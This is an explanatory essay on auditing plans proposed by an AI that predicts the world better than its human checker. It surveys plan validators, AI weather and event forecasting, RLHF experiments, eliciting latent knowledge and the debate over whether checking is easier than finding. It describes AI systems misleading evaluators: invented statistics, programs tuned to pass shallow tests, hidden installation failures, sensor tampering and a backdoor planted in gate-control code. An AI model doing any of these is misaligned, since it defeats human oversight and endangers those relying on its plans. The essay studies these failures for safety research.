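# Checking an AI's plan when the AI predicts the world better than its human auditor

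## What does it mean to check a plan against a world model?

Checking a plan means predicting what it would lead to before anyone carries it out, and deciding whether that result is acceptable. Senior engineers do this with junior engineers' drawings, and boards do it with budgets. In AI safety, the case of interest is an AI system drawing up a plan that a person has to approve or reject. This gets hard once the AI predicts the world better than the person does, because the person has to judge the plan using worse predictions than the ones that produced it. The person can then mistake a good plan for a reckless one, or a harmful plan for a sensible one, even when the AI is honest and pursues exactly the goals the person would choose for it.

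The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan. The *auditor* is the person or team who must approve or reject it, together with their tools, so an engineer with a good flood simulator is a better-informed auditor than the same engineer without one. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them as events unfold ("open the gate if the water passes a certain mark"). A *world model*, sometimes called a dynamics model, is whatever one uses to predict the results of an action, such as a set of equations, a neural network or thirty years of experience with the same dam. The *value* of a plan is how good its outcomes are on average, weighted by the probabilities that a given world model assigns to them. A plan therefore has one value under the planner's model and another under the auditor's.

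A little notation makes this exact. The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards (short examples can do without the last). In its general form, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ if someone takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is a number for how good or bad that step is. A plan π, started from a known state, gives a probability to every possible history of events: multiply the transition probabilities along the way. The value of the plan is then

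V(π) = the sum, over all histories, of (probability of the history under T) × (total reward along it).

T_P is the planner's model and V_P the values it yields; T_A and V_A are the auditor's. The *model gap* is the difference between what T_P and T_A predict for the same actions.

### One model for both sides

If planner and auditor share one correct model, checking is mechanical. Researchers in automated planning have done it for decades with programs called plan validators. A modeller describes the problem in a formal language, most often PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), listing each action's preconditions and effects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. The robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple.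 Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. A validator starts from the initial state and checks the plan one action at a time. Tucking has no preconditions and leaves the robot tucked and crouched. Moving requires both, so the move is legal. After the last action the block is at its destination, so the plan passes. Without the tuck, the plan would fail at the move.

The standard program for checking a plan against a world model is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). It counts a plan as valid if the plan can be executed and the final state satisfies the goal. A VAL-style validator can also identify what went wrong. The one that *SCOPE* (2026) builds into an AI agent returns the position of the failing action, the conditions that action violated and the goals left unmet.

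Validation is attractive for oversight because checking a plan takes a single pass, while finding one may require searching an enormous space. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) write in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that a validator should be simple software that people can inspect more easily than the planner. They add that this no longer holds when the planning language gets complicated, with actions that overlap in time and rules that experts read in different ways. They therefore stated the rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator follows them. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses another proof assistant, Lean, to offer a similar guarantee that if the check returns true, the plan solves the original problem.

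The procedure hardly changes when outcomes depend on chance. The auditor estimates the plan's value by simulating it many times, or computes it exactly by summing over the possible histories. The model is less reliable on long plans because errors in single steps accumulate, as Yang and colleagues note. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

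A validator guarantees only that a plan solves the problem as someone wrote it down. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agents, reports that when language models write PDDL descriptions themselves, the descriptions are mostly well-formed but capture the intended problem only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on one benchmark. Newer models may well do better. But when a description is wrong, even a flawless validator can approve a plan that doesn't solve the intended problem.

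### Two models

If the human's model of the robot is different, and the only precondition for moving is that the robot is in the right place, a validator running on that model will pass the original plan, but it will also pass a shorter one without the tuck. The human will see the tuck as a wasted step, and if they remove it, the robot may fall over, even though the validator checked both plans correctly against the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues treat the planner's model and the human's as separate, and note that a plan can be optimal in the first but not in the second. Their remedy, model reconciliation, changes the human's model until the plan makes sense in it.

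Alignment researchers reached the same problem from a different starting point. In "An unaligned benchmark" (2018), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a system that learns a model of the world, searches it for promising sequences of actions and prefers those that human judges rate highly. He worried that a powerful search would find plans that merely look good, because the judges understand less than the model captures. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded, published a report on the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, meaning whatever the model must represent internally to make its predictions.

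### A reservoir before a storm

A storm is heading for a reservoir, and the operator has three options. Holding the water is worth +10 if the inflow is light, because the water is useful later, and −100 if the inflow is heavy and the reservoir overflows. Releasing water now is worth −5 either way. The third option is to open an old spillway, a channel that carries water past the dam. The auditor is certain that this is worth +8, but the flow would damage the dam's foundations, and the true value is −40.

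The auditor puts the chance of heavy inflow at 5%, but the planner correctly puts it at 30%. The auditor computes the expected value of holding as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, and the planner computes it as 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × (−100) = −23.

| Plan | Auditor's model | Planner's model (correct) | Auditor's value | Planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 5% chance of heavy inflow | 30% chance of heavy inflow | 4.5 | −23 |
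| Release water now | Same loss in every case | Same loss in every case | −5 | −5 |
| Open the old spillway | Works as designed | Damages the foundations | 8 | −40 |

The planner proposes releasing water, the best of the three plans, but the auditor ranks it last. The auditor's ranking is the reverse of the true order.

Two kinds of gap between the models produce this. Both models include heavy inflow but give it different probabilities. Damage to the foundations is missing from the auditor's model, so the auditor has no probability to revise. The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Of those two plans, holding is better than releasing whenever the chance of heavy inflow is below about 13.6%. An auditor who put the chance at 12% would be 18 points too low and would wrongly choose to hold, while one who put it at 90% would be 60 points too high but would rightly choose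 to release. Yang and colleagues observe that, for world models generally, more accurate predictions do not always lead to correct decisions.

One storm will not show whether the AI or the auditor was right. The inflow will be light seven times in ten. In those cases, holding the water would have been worth +10, and the auditor will feel vindicated.

Suppose the planner recommends a release and the auditor balks. Three things could be in doubt, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. The planner's model may be inaccurate. If the right figure were 5% rather than 30%, holding would beat releasing. The planner may also misreport its model, for example by recommending the spillway without mentioning the damage to the foundations that its model includes. Finally, the planner's goals may differ from the auditor's. It might predict everything correctly, report all of it, and still favour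 the spillway because its objective counts stored water and ignores repair bills. In the table, the planner's model is correct, nobody lies, and both sides use the same rewards, but the auditor still ranks the options backwards.

### Where AI models already predict better

The example matters only if AI systems can out-predict the people who check them. In weather forecasting they have begun to, most clearly for hurricane tracks. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported preliminary figures for 13 storms in the 2025 Atlantic season. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, against 360 for the main US physics-based model. The margin over human specialists, who see all the models before they issue a forecast, was much thinner. The National Hurricane Center's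 *Verification 2025* found that its official forecasts beat most models that year, but that DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. The lead looked firmer by 2026, when Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) showed the model ahead of the official forecast and every other public track model across three ocean basins up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) claims an extra day of warning.

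Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, came close to being a reservoir case. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models first predicted that the storm would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. An official who relied on the conventional models would have seen little point in a plan to evacuate that coast. The forecasters who now rely on DeepMind's model can't explain its predictions either. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the meteorologist Michael Lowry said of such models. The Hurricane Center has still added the model to its own tools, so it has closed part of the gap by using the model's predictions without knowing the reasons for them.

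AI's advantage in hurricane forecasting is uneven. The Center's blended forecast predicted Isaias's intensity better than DeepMind's did. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model beat its physics-based counterpart on tracks in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. An official at the Center also told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

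A reservoir operator cares most about rare events, and studies conflict on how well AI models predict them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites one study that found AI models worse than physics-based ones on record heat, cold and wind, and another that found them marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the poor results for AI models come from scoring single-valued forecasts. When they compared forecasts that give probabilities, the AI models clearly beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble, including on record-breaking heat. A plan's value depends on probabilities, so this is the more relevant test, though it covers heat and not rainfall or rivers.

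Forecasts of politics, economics and other public events are more contested. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three by a statistically clear margin. As of May 2026, professionals still led individual bots. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not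 necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only the next four months.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has a stake, but the Institute concedes its main objection, that the human baseline dates from 2024. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the model had been shown. This matters for plan checking because a model would have no market prices to draw on when predicting, for example, whether a particular dam's foundations will hold.

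Checking a plan requires forecasting what will happen *if* someone acts, whereas most tournament questions concern events that the forecaster's decisions don't affect, such as a hurricane's path. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blogger's account of talks with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that when the Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. Causal questions are even harder because no one can observe what would have happened under the other choice. To get around that, the Institute is using a computer strategy game, where it can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

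In the reservoir example, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 most strongly supports the planner's advantage in predicting the storm (30% against 5%). There is much less evidence so far that an AI system would do better than the dam's own engineers on the causal question of what the water would do to the foundations if someone opened the spillway.

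## What goes wrong when the auditor relies on their own model?

The table shows both mistakes the reservoir auditor can make. Suppose they approve a plan only if, by their own figures, it beats what they would otherwise do, which is to hold the water. They value holding at 4.5, the release at −5 and the spillway at 8, so they reject the release and approve the spillway. Rejecting the release is a *false rejection* because it was the best plan available, and approving the spillway is a *false acceptance* because it was the worst.

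By the correct figures, the false rejection loses 18 points, because the auditor holds the water (−23) when they could have released some (−5). The false acceptance loses 35, because they get −40 instead of −5. A false rejection leaves the auditor where they would have been without the AI, while a false acceptance leaves them 17 points worse off. That is a reason to lean towards rejection, but only where the fallback, here holding the water, is tolerable. If heavy inflow were certain, holding the water would lose 100 points, and an auditor who refused every unfamiliar plan would do worse than one who opened the spillway.

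The auditor's mistake depends on what the planner proposes. A planner that shares the auditor's goals and reports honestly will propose the release, and the auditor will reject it. If every planner behaved like this, the main harm from the model gap would be a lot of rejected good advice. But developers train many AI systems on human approval, and a planner rewarded for the auditor's approval will learn to propose the spillway. It can learn this without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and the auditor scores the spillway at 8 and the release at −5.

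### Searching for the auditor's errors

If the planner's model is correct, as in the table, the auditor's value for any plan is the true value plus the auditor's error:

V_A(π) = V_P(π) + [V_A(π) − V_P(π)].

The error is 0 for the release, 27.5 for holding the water and 48 for the spillway, so the auditor's favourite plan is also the one they overrate most. V_A is the sum of the true value and this error, and a planner that searches for the highest V_A will raise whichever part is easier to raise. The true value is soon limited, since the reservoir holds only so much water and the best outcome for a dam in a storm is no damage. The error has no such limit, because there is no limit to what the auditor may have failed to consider.

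An auditor will tend to overrate the plan they rate highest, even if nobody is seeking approval. Suppose 100 plans are all worth nothing, and the auditor's estimate of each is off by a random amount, as often too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will be about 25 on average. With ten plans it would be about 15, and with a million about 49. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse: whoever picks the plan with the highest of many noisy estimates should expect it to be worth less than estimated, because errors in its favor helped it rank first.

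If the plans also differ in true value, part of the winner's score is real. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average plan is then σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors. If the two are equal, half the lead is real and half is error. An auditor who knows both standard deviations can remove the disappointment, on average, by moving every estimate towards the average.

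That correction does not help the reservoir auditor. Marking every plan down by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, with the spillway plan still on top. The auditor's error is also systematic. Because they don't know about the weak foundations, they overrate every plan that sends water down the old spillway, and a planner that has learned from enough of their verdicts can exploit this repeatedly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) writes in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the errors too.

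Christiano's 2018 description of a planning system is the classic account of what a strong search does with such errors. The system's world model predicts what its sensors will show after any sequence of actions. People score the sequences that look most promising, the system learns to imitate their scores, and it searches for high-scoring sequences using roughly the same method as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

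The argument is that as the system improves, the people scoring it stop understanding the reasons for many individual actions and can only judge whether the predicted consequences look good. They see those consequences through sensors, which give a narrow view of the world. Sensor readings are far less constrained than the world itself, so it is easier to make the view look good than to make the world good. In the extreme case, the plan tampers with the sensors, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) address in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

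Christiano considers two fixes and rejects both. The first is for the judges to score plans by whether people remain in control. But it is hard to tell whether people are in control or merely feel that they are, and a strong search will exploit any gap between the two. The second is for the judges to look further ahead and ask whether people get what they want when they try to use their control. To answer that, the judges must decide how good the outcome is for a whole world and a distant future, which is the question they were trying to avoid. They also can't expect to catch tricks by reading through the actions, because they will miss things once plans are complicated. The search keeps whatever scores well, so in effect it selects for the tricks they miss.

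Christiano offers no experiment for any of this, and he phrases the central step as a strong suspicion. The argument depends on two design choices, a very powerful search and human scores as its target. It applies even to an AI that faithfully pursues high scores. Christiano treats the possibility that an AI picks up strange goals of its own as a separate danger.

### Evaluators who approved the wrong thing

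Small versions of this problem have appeared in experiments since 2017, when Amodei and colleagues reported on a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball from the judgments of people watching videos of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball when the evaluators believed it was holding it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The hand could learn this without any model of its evaluators, because a pose that looked like a grasp on video earned the same reward as a grasp.

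Lang and Forré also describe two examples from 2024 in which a program stood in for the human evaluator. In the example from Cloud and colleagues, the overseer couldn't see whether the AI had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the AI learned to approach the ghost. In the example from Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file without the overseer's knowledge, and the overseer concluded that the model had completed its checklist.

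*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings, and they then adjust the first model until the second scores its outputs highly. Earlier researchers had shown misleading behaviour by prompting models to deceive or by building rewards that encouraged cheating. Wen and colleagues tested whether it would appear when nobody tried to produce it.

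The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people online, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

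For the passage questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one from ratings of arguments on this task and one from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming they had too few ratings, so they imitated how evaluators test programs. People in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

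| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

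The models' actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, while the false acceptance rate (last column) rose by 18 to 24 points. When the models had been trained on the task's own ratings, the evaluators did worse than chance on the passage questions.

The evaluators' comments help explain how. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often undermined itself, for example by arguing for one answer and then defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, with subtler fallacies and more plausible invented evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model's wrong programs usually failed the first of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote before RLHF, but passed all of them afterwards. This happened even where its programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, down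 from 58.3%. Its code also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on the tests it had learned to pass.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's output. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people didn't drive the result either, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

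The experiment is useful for plan checking because the models' ability hardly changed. The gap in knowledge between model and evaluator stayed about the same, but evaluators still accepted more wrong outputs because training had fitted those outputs to the evaluators' weak spots.

The experiment was also limited. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and they answered questions and solved puzzles, whereas a planner would propose actions. The evaluators had little time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so the results can't show how an expert with a full day would have done. They tested one automatic defence, a probe that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. A probe of this kind had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write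 sabotaged code. On the models in this experiment it did little better than guessing. Perhaps those models had no internal sign of dishonesty to find, because they had only drifted towards whatever people believed.

### What the auditor saw and what the auditor believed

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when training on a misled evaluator must go wrong. In their model the AI sees the whole state of the world, and the human sees only part of it. From what they see, the human forms a belief about what happened, and then says which of two histories they prefer. The larger the difference between the histories' expected returns under that belief, the more reliably they pick the better one. (The return is the total reward along a history.)

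If the human saw everything, their choices would reveal the return of every history up to a constant, and the constant makes no difference to which policy is best. A *policy* here is a rule for choosing actions, so it is a plan in the sense used above. When the human sees only part, standard RLHF still treats their choices as choices between the histories that really occurred. It therefore learns a different quantity:

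G_obs(history) = the sum, over all histories the human thinks possible given what they saw, of (their belief in that history) × (its return).

A policy trained on this maximises how good things look to the human.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only the log. A failed installation produces an error message, but the assistant can redirect the message so that the system discards it. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or failed and hid the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an untouched system is worth 0, a failure with a visible message −5, and a failure with a hidden message −6, since it is harder to repair. A trusting user who sees a clean log might put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, and so value the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the failure then earns −0.6 and showing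 it earns −5, so training favours hiding, as it would whenever the user put the chance of a hidden failure below five in six.

Lang and colleagues call the amount by which a history looks better than it is its *overestimation error*, which in this example is 5.4 for the hidden failure. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which a history looks worse than it is. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the human sees, a policy produced by RLHF that falls short of the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means increasing the average overestimation error. Overjustification means giving up real value to reduce the average underestimation error. For example, a reservoir planner would be overjustifying if it ordered an expensive and pointless survey before every release because auditors like surveys.

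These evaluators judge the past, whereas a plan auditor predicts the future, but the same algebra applies. If the auditor's world model replaces the evaluator's belief, G_obs becomes V_A. Lang and colleagues also note that a human who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly from the true dynamics of the world would give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the expected return. They call this limiting case unrealistic, but it matters more for plans than for their own setting.

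Lang and colleagues also suggest a way to repair the feedback. If we know the evaluator's mistaken belief, the learner can treat the feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. For example, if someone praises a robot hand that is only in front of the ball, and we know they think the hand is holding it, the learner can infer that they like grasping. In small experiments, modelling the human's limited view this way could improve the result. They also found cases where the feedback is so ambiguous that the learned policy can be arbitrarily bad.

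Lang and Forré extend this idea by describing a person's beliefs in terms of *features*, the higher-level properties of a situation that the person cares about, because people don't hold probabilities for entire histories. A history's true worth is the sum, over features, of how much of each feature is actually present times how much the person values it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the amounts they believe are present. Someone who knows the feedback and both sets of amounts can try to solve for how much the person values each feature.

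In the reservoir example, suppose opening the spillway has two features, the relief it gives (worth +8 to the auditor) and the damage it does to the foundations (worth −48). The plan's true value is −40, but the auditor expects the relief and not the damage, so they score it at 8. Ordinary training would attribute that 8 to opening the spillway, while a learner with a model of the auditor's beliefs attributes it to relief without damage. The learner still doesn't know how the auditor values damage. It can learn this if the auditor also scores a case where they do believe there is damage, such as photographs of a cracked foundation at another dam, and gives it −48. The learner can then add the two values and infer that the auditor would strongly object to the plan they just approved if they knew about the damage.

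Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the real mix of features in every possible history is a weighted sum of the mixes that the person believes in across the cases they judge. They call a belief model *complete* when the feedback determines the value of every history. Their condition guarantees completeness, and it is also necessary if nothing is known beforehand about the person's values. If an auditor never judges a case in which they believe the foundation is damaged, their feedback can't determine the value of damage, however many plans they score.

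The assumptions are strong. The value a person places on a history must be a sum of contributions from a fixed list of features. The learner must know that list, the real amount of each feature in every history and the amount the person believes is there. The main theory also assumes that the person gives an exact score to every case they see. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can write down a real person's features, so they show that an approximate belief model suffices if it is complete and flexible enough to represent everything compatible with the person's true beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they call this proposal preliminary and leave it for others to test.

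The method needs the real amount of each feature in every history, which the reservoir auditor doesn't know. To get from the auditor's scores to −40, the learner has to already know that the spillway plan damages the foundations. So the method can stop a planner from learning the wrong goals from a misled teacher if the planner's predictions are right, but an auditor checking a single plan still has to decide whether to believe those predictions.

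### Is checking easier than finding?

Automated validators can check a robot's plan in a single pass, which suggests that checking a plan may be much easier than finding one. But they share the planner's model of the world, so their success doesn't show that a weaker auditor could always keep up and avoid being misled. A human auditor would likewise have to know everything the planner knows that bears on whether the plan is good. Alignment researchers call this condition *informed oversight*.

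A flaw can be easy for the planner to plant and very hard for the auditor to find. Suppose the plan is a program that controls a dam's gates from five gauges, each of which can show 10,000 different values, so there are 10²⁰ combinations of readings. The planner picks one combination and adds a line that opens every gate when it appears. An auditor who knows the combination can find the flaw with a single test, but one who tries a billion combinations at random has about one chance in 100 billion of hitting it. The auditor could also find the line by reading the code, unless the code is as tangled as the programs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators gave up on reading.

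Yudkowsky argues that the best plans an AI could offer will all lack informed oversight. He has in mind what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people could already see how to do it, they would not need the AI. A plan worth asking for therefore rests on something the AI has worked out and they have not, at the very least the fact that these particular actions lead to the result they want. People who lack that knowledge can't use what they do know to work out everything the plan will do. An AI whose plans they could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He compares the plan to an air conditioner shown to someone from the thirteenth century. Even with the whole design in front of them, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because it depends on laws of physics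 they have never heard of. "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", he concludes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task.)

One step of this argument doesn't hold for every plan. People may fail to find a plan because they lack the facts or because the search is too long, and only a lack of facts stops them from checking it. Someone who could never work out a timetable for 500 trains can still confirm that no two trains in it share a platform. For plans of that kind, people can learn the fact Yudkowsky says they lack by checking the plan. The spillway case is more like the air conditioner. The auditor understands every word of the plan and had only three plans to choose from, so the length of the search wasn't the problem. They approve it because their model of the dam leaves something out.

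Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, checking is far easier than generating in virtually every domain. He also doubts that AI systems will understand the world in ways alien to people. They might know much the same things as people but be faster and cheaper, and most of their scientific knowledge might come from explicit reasoning that a human scientist could recognise. He expects them to transform the world before they need superhuman understanding of much of it. If he is right, the planner's advantage will lie mostly in search, and plans will tend to resemble the timetable.

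Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and here he offers little more than an appeal to experience. He concedes in a footnote that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering, however long they studied the proposed actions. He also concedes that training may find opaque models of the world more efficiently than science can, so that even AI systems that are trying to help end up knowing things people don't. The hurricane models are a modest example, since forecasters now rely on predictions that none of them can explain. Neither author has evidence about how much of a future planner's advantage will be of this sort.

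Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, has argued against the general principle that checking is easier than finding. People who believe it often think of problems like equations or passwords, which belong to NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check. Because NP is defined by quick checking, it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

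Nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who orders a program that stops can insist on one that obviously stops and reject the rest, just as someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for a taller one instead of precisely measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches. The counterexample therefore proves that there is no general law, but it leaves open whether the plans people want are hard to check when people can be this selective. Being selective also means rejecting plans that are good but not obviously good, and the reservoir release would be one of them.

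Wentworth answers that fussiness fails against an adversary, because someone trying to get a bad plan through will look for one that seems clearly fine. The reservoir example shows that it can also fail without an adversary. A programmer who can't tell whether a program stops usually knows that they can't tell, and sends it back. But the reservoir auditor's model makes them certain that the spillway will work, so they would approve the plan under even the strictest standard of obviousness.

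The two sides also disagree about how much an auditor has to catch. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but reviewers miss a great deal, and Wentworth remarks that few people would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. Defenders of checking reply that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work. That is plausible for a stream of small tasks, where a planner that cheats will eventually be caught and replaced, but it is much less reassuring for a single plan with irreversible effects, such as one that undermines a dam.

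Their better point is that a flaw can be easy to confirm once someone has found it. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, if necessary by using the hole to break in. An auditor could therefore do well with help from other AI systems that look for flaws and point them out. Wentworth isn't persuaded. He regards jury trials as wildly unreliable, and takes them as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a valid objection even when a lawyer spells it out for them.

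Pointed objections from a second system help more when the auditor has overlooked something than when they have misjudged a probability. If the system told the reservoir auditor to look at the foundations under the spillway, which they had never thought to question, they could send an engineer to drill a sample and have an answer in a few days. But if it told them that the chance of heavy inflow was 30% and not 5%, they would have no similar way to check.

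## Can the auditor ask the planner's model what will happen?

The planner's model contains both the real chance of heavy inflow and the weakness of the foundations, so the reservoir auditor wouldn't have to discover either themselves if they could get truthful answers from it. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting such answers, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

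The SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The AI that operates them plans as Christiano described in 2018, by searching for actions whose predicted results people would rate highly. Its world model, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people rate the predicted videos.

If the planner's model predicts a video of the outcome, people can judge a plan without understanding its steps. Someone with no idea what 300 actuator movements will do can still see whether the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. But the video shows only what the camera records. A plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces the same video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so the people rating the videos will score the two plans equally.

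Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. Even a person who visits the vault and writes a report is one more sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. They also dislike a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

If a plan will make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the video correctly. So the auditor could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject the plan if the answer is no, without learning how the theft would have worked.

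The argument covers only facts that affect something the predictor had to predict. A reservoir model trained on water levels alone may not represent the dam's foundations, because damage to them would not change any reading in its training data. If its developers had also trained it on seepage readings from under the dam, it would need to represent the damage, or something close to it, to predict those readings well.

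### Two reporters with the same score

To question the predictor, developers would add a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are sure what happened, for example because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was blatant. Developers would hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when people can't check its answers.

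Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart. The *direct translator* takes what the predictor's internal state represents and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the room" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. At the reservoir, the two would answer like this:

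| Question about opening the spillway | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Will the water level fall? | Yes | Yes |
| Will the flow damage the foundations? | Yes | No |
| How likely is heavy inflow? | 30% | 5% |

Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 past operations of the dam, and the engineers know how each one turned out. Their beliefs then match what happened, so both reporters get all 1,000 right. If the engineers misjudged five operations in some consistent way, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 of their answers while the direct translator matches 995, so training will favour the simulator. Once the human simulator is answering the auditor's questions, the planner again gains by finding plans that fool people.

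Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their set-up, an evaluator scores the AI's answers by the evaluator's own best guess, and the AI is capable enough to give the highest-scoring answers under any change of circumstances. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every such AI reproduces the evaluator's judgments. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, as long as the training method does not favor some equally high-scoring AIs over others.

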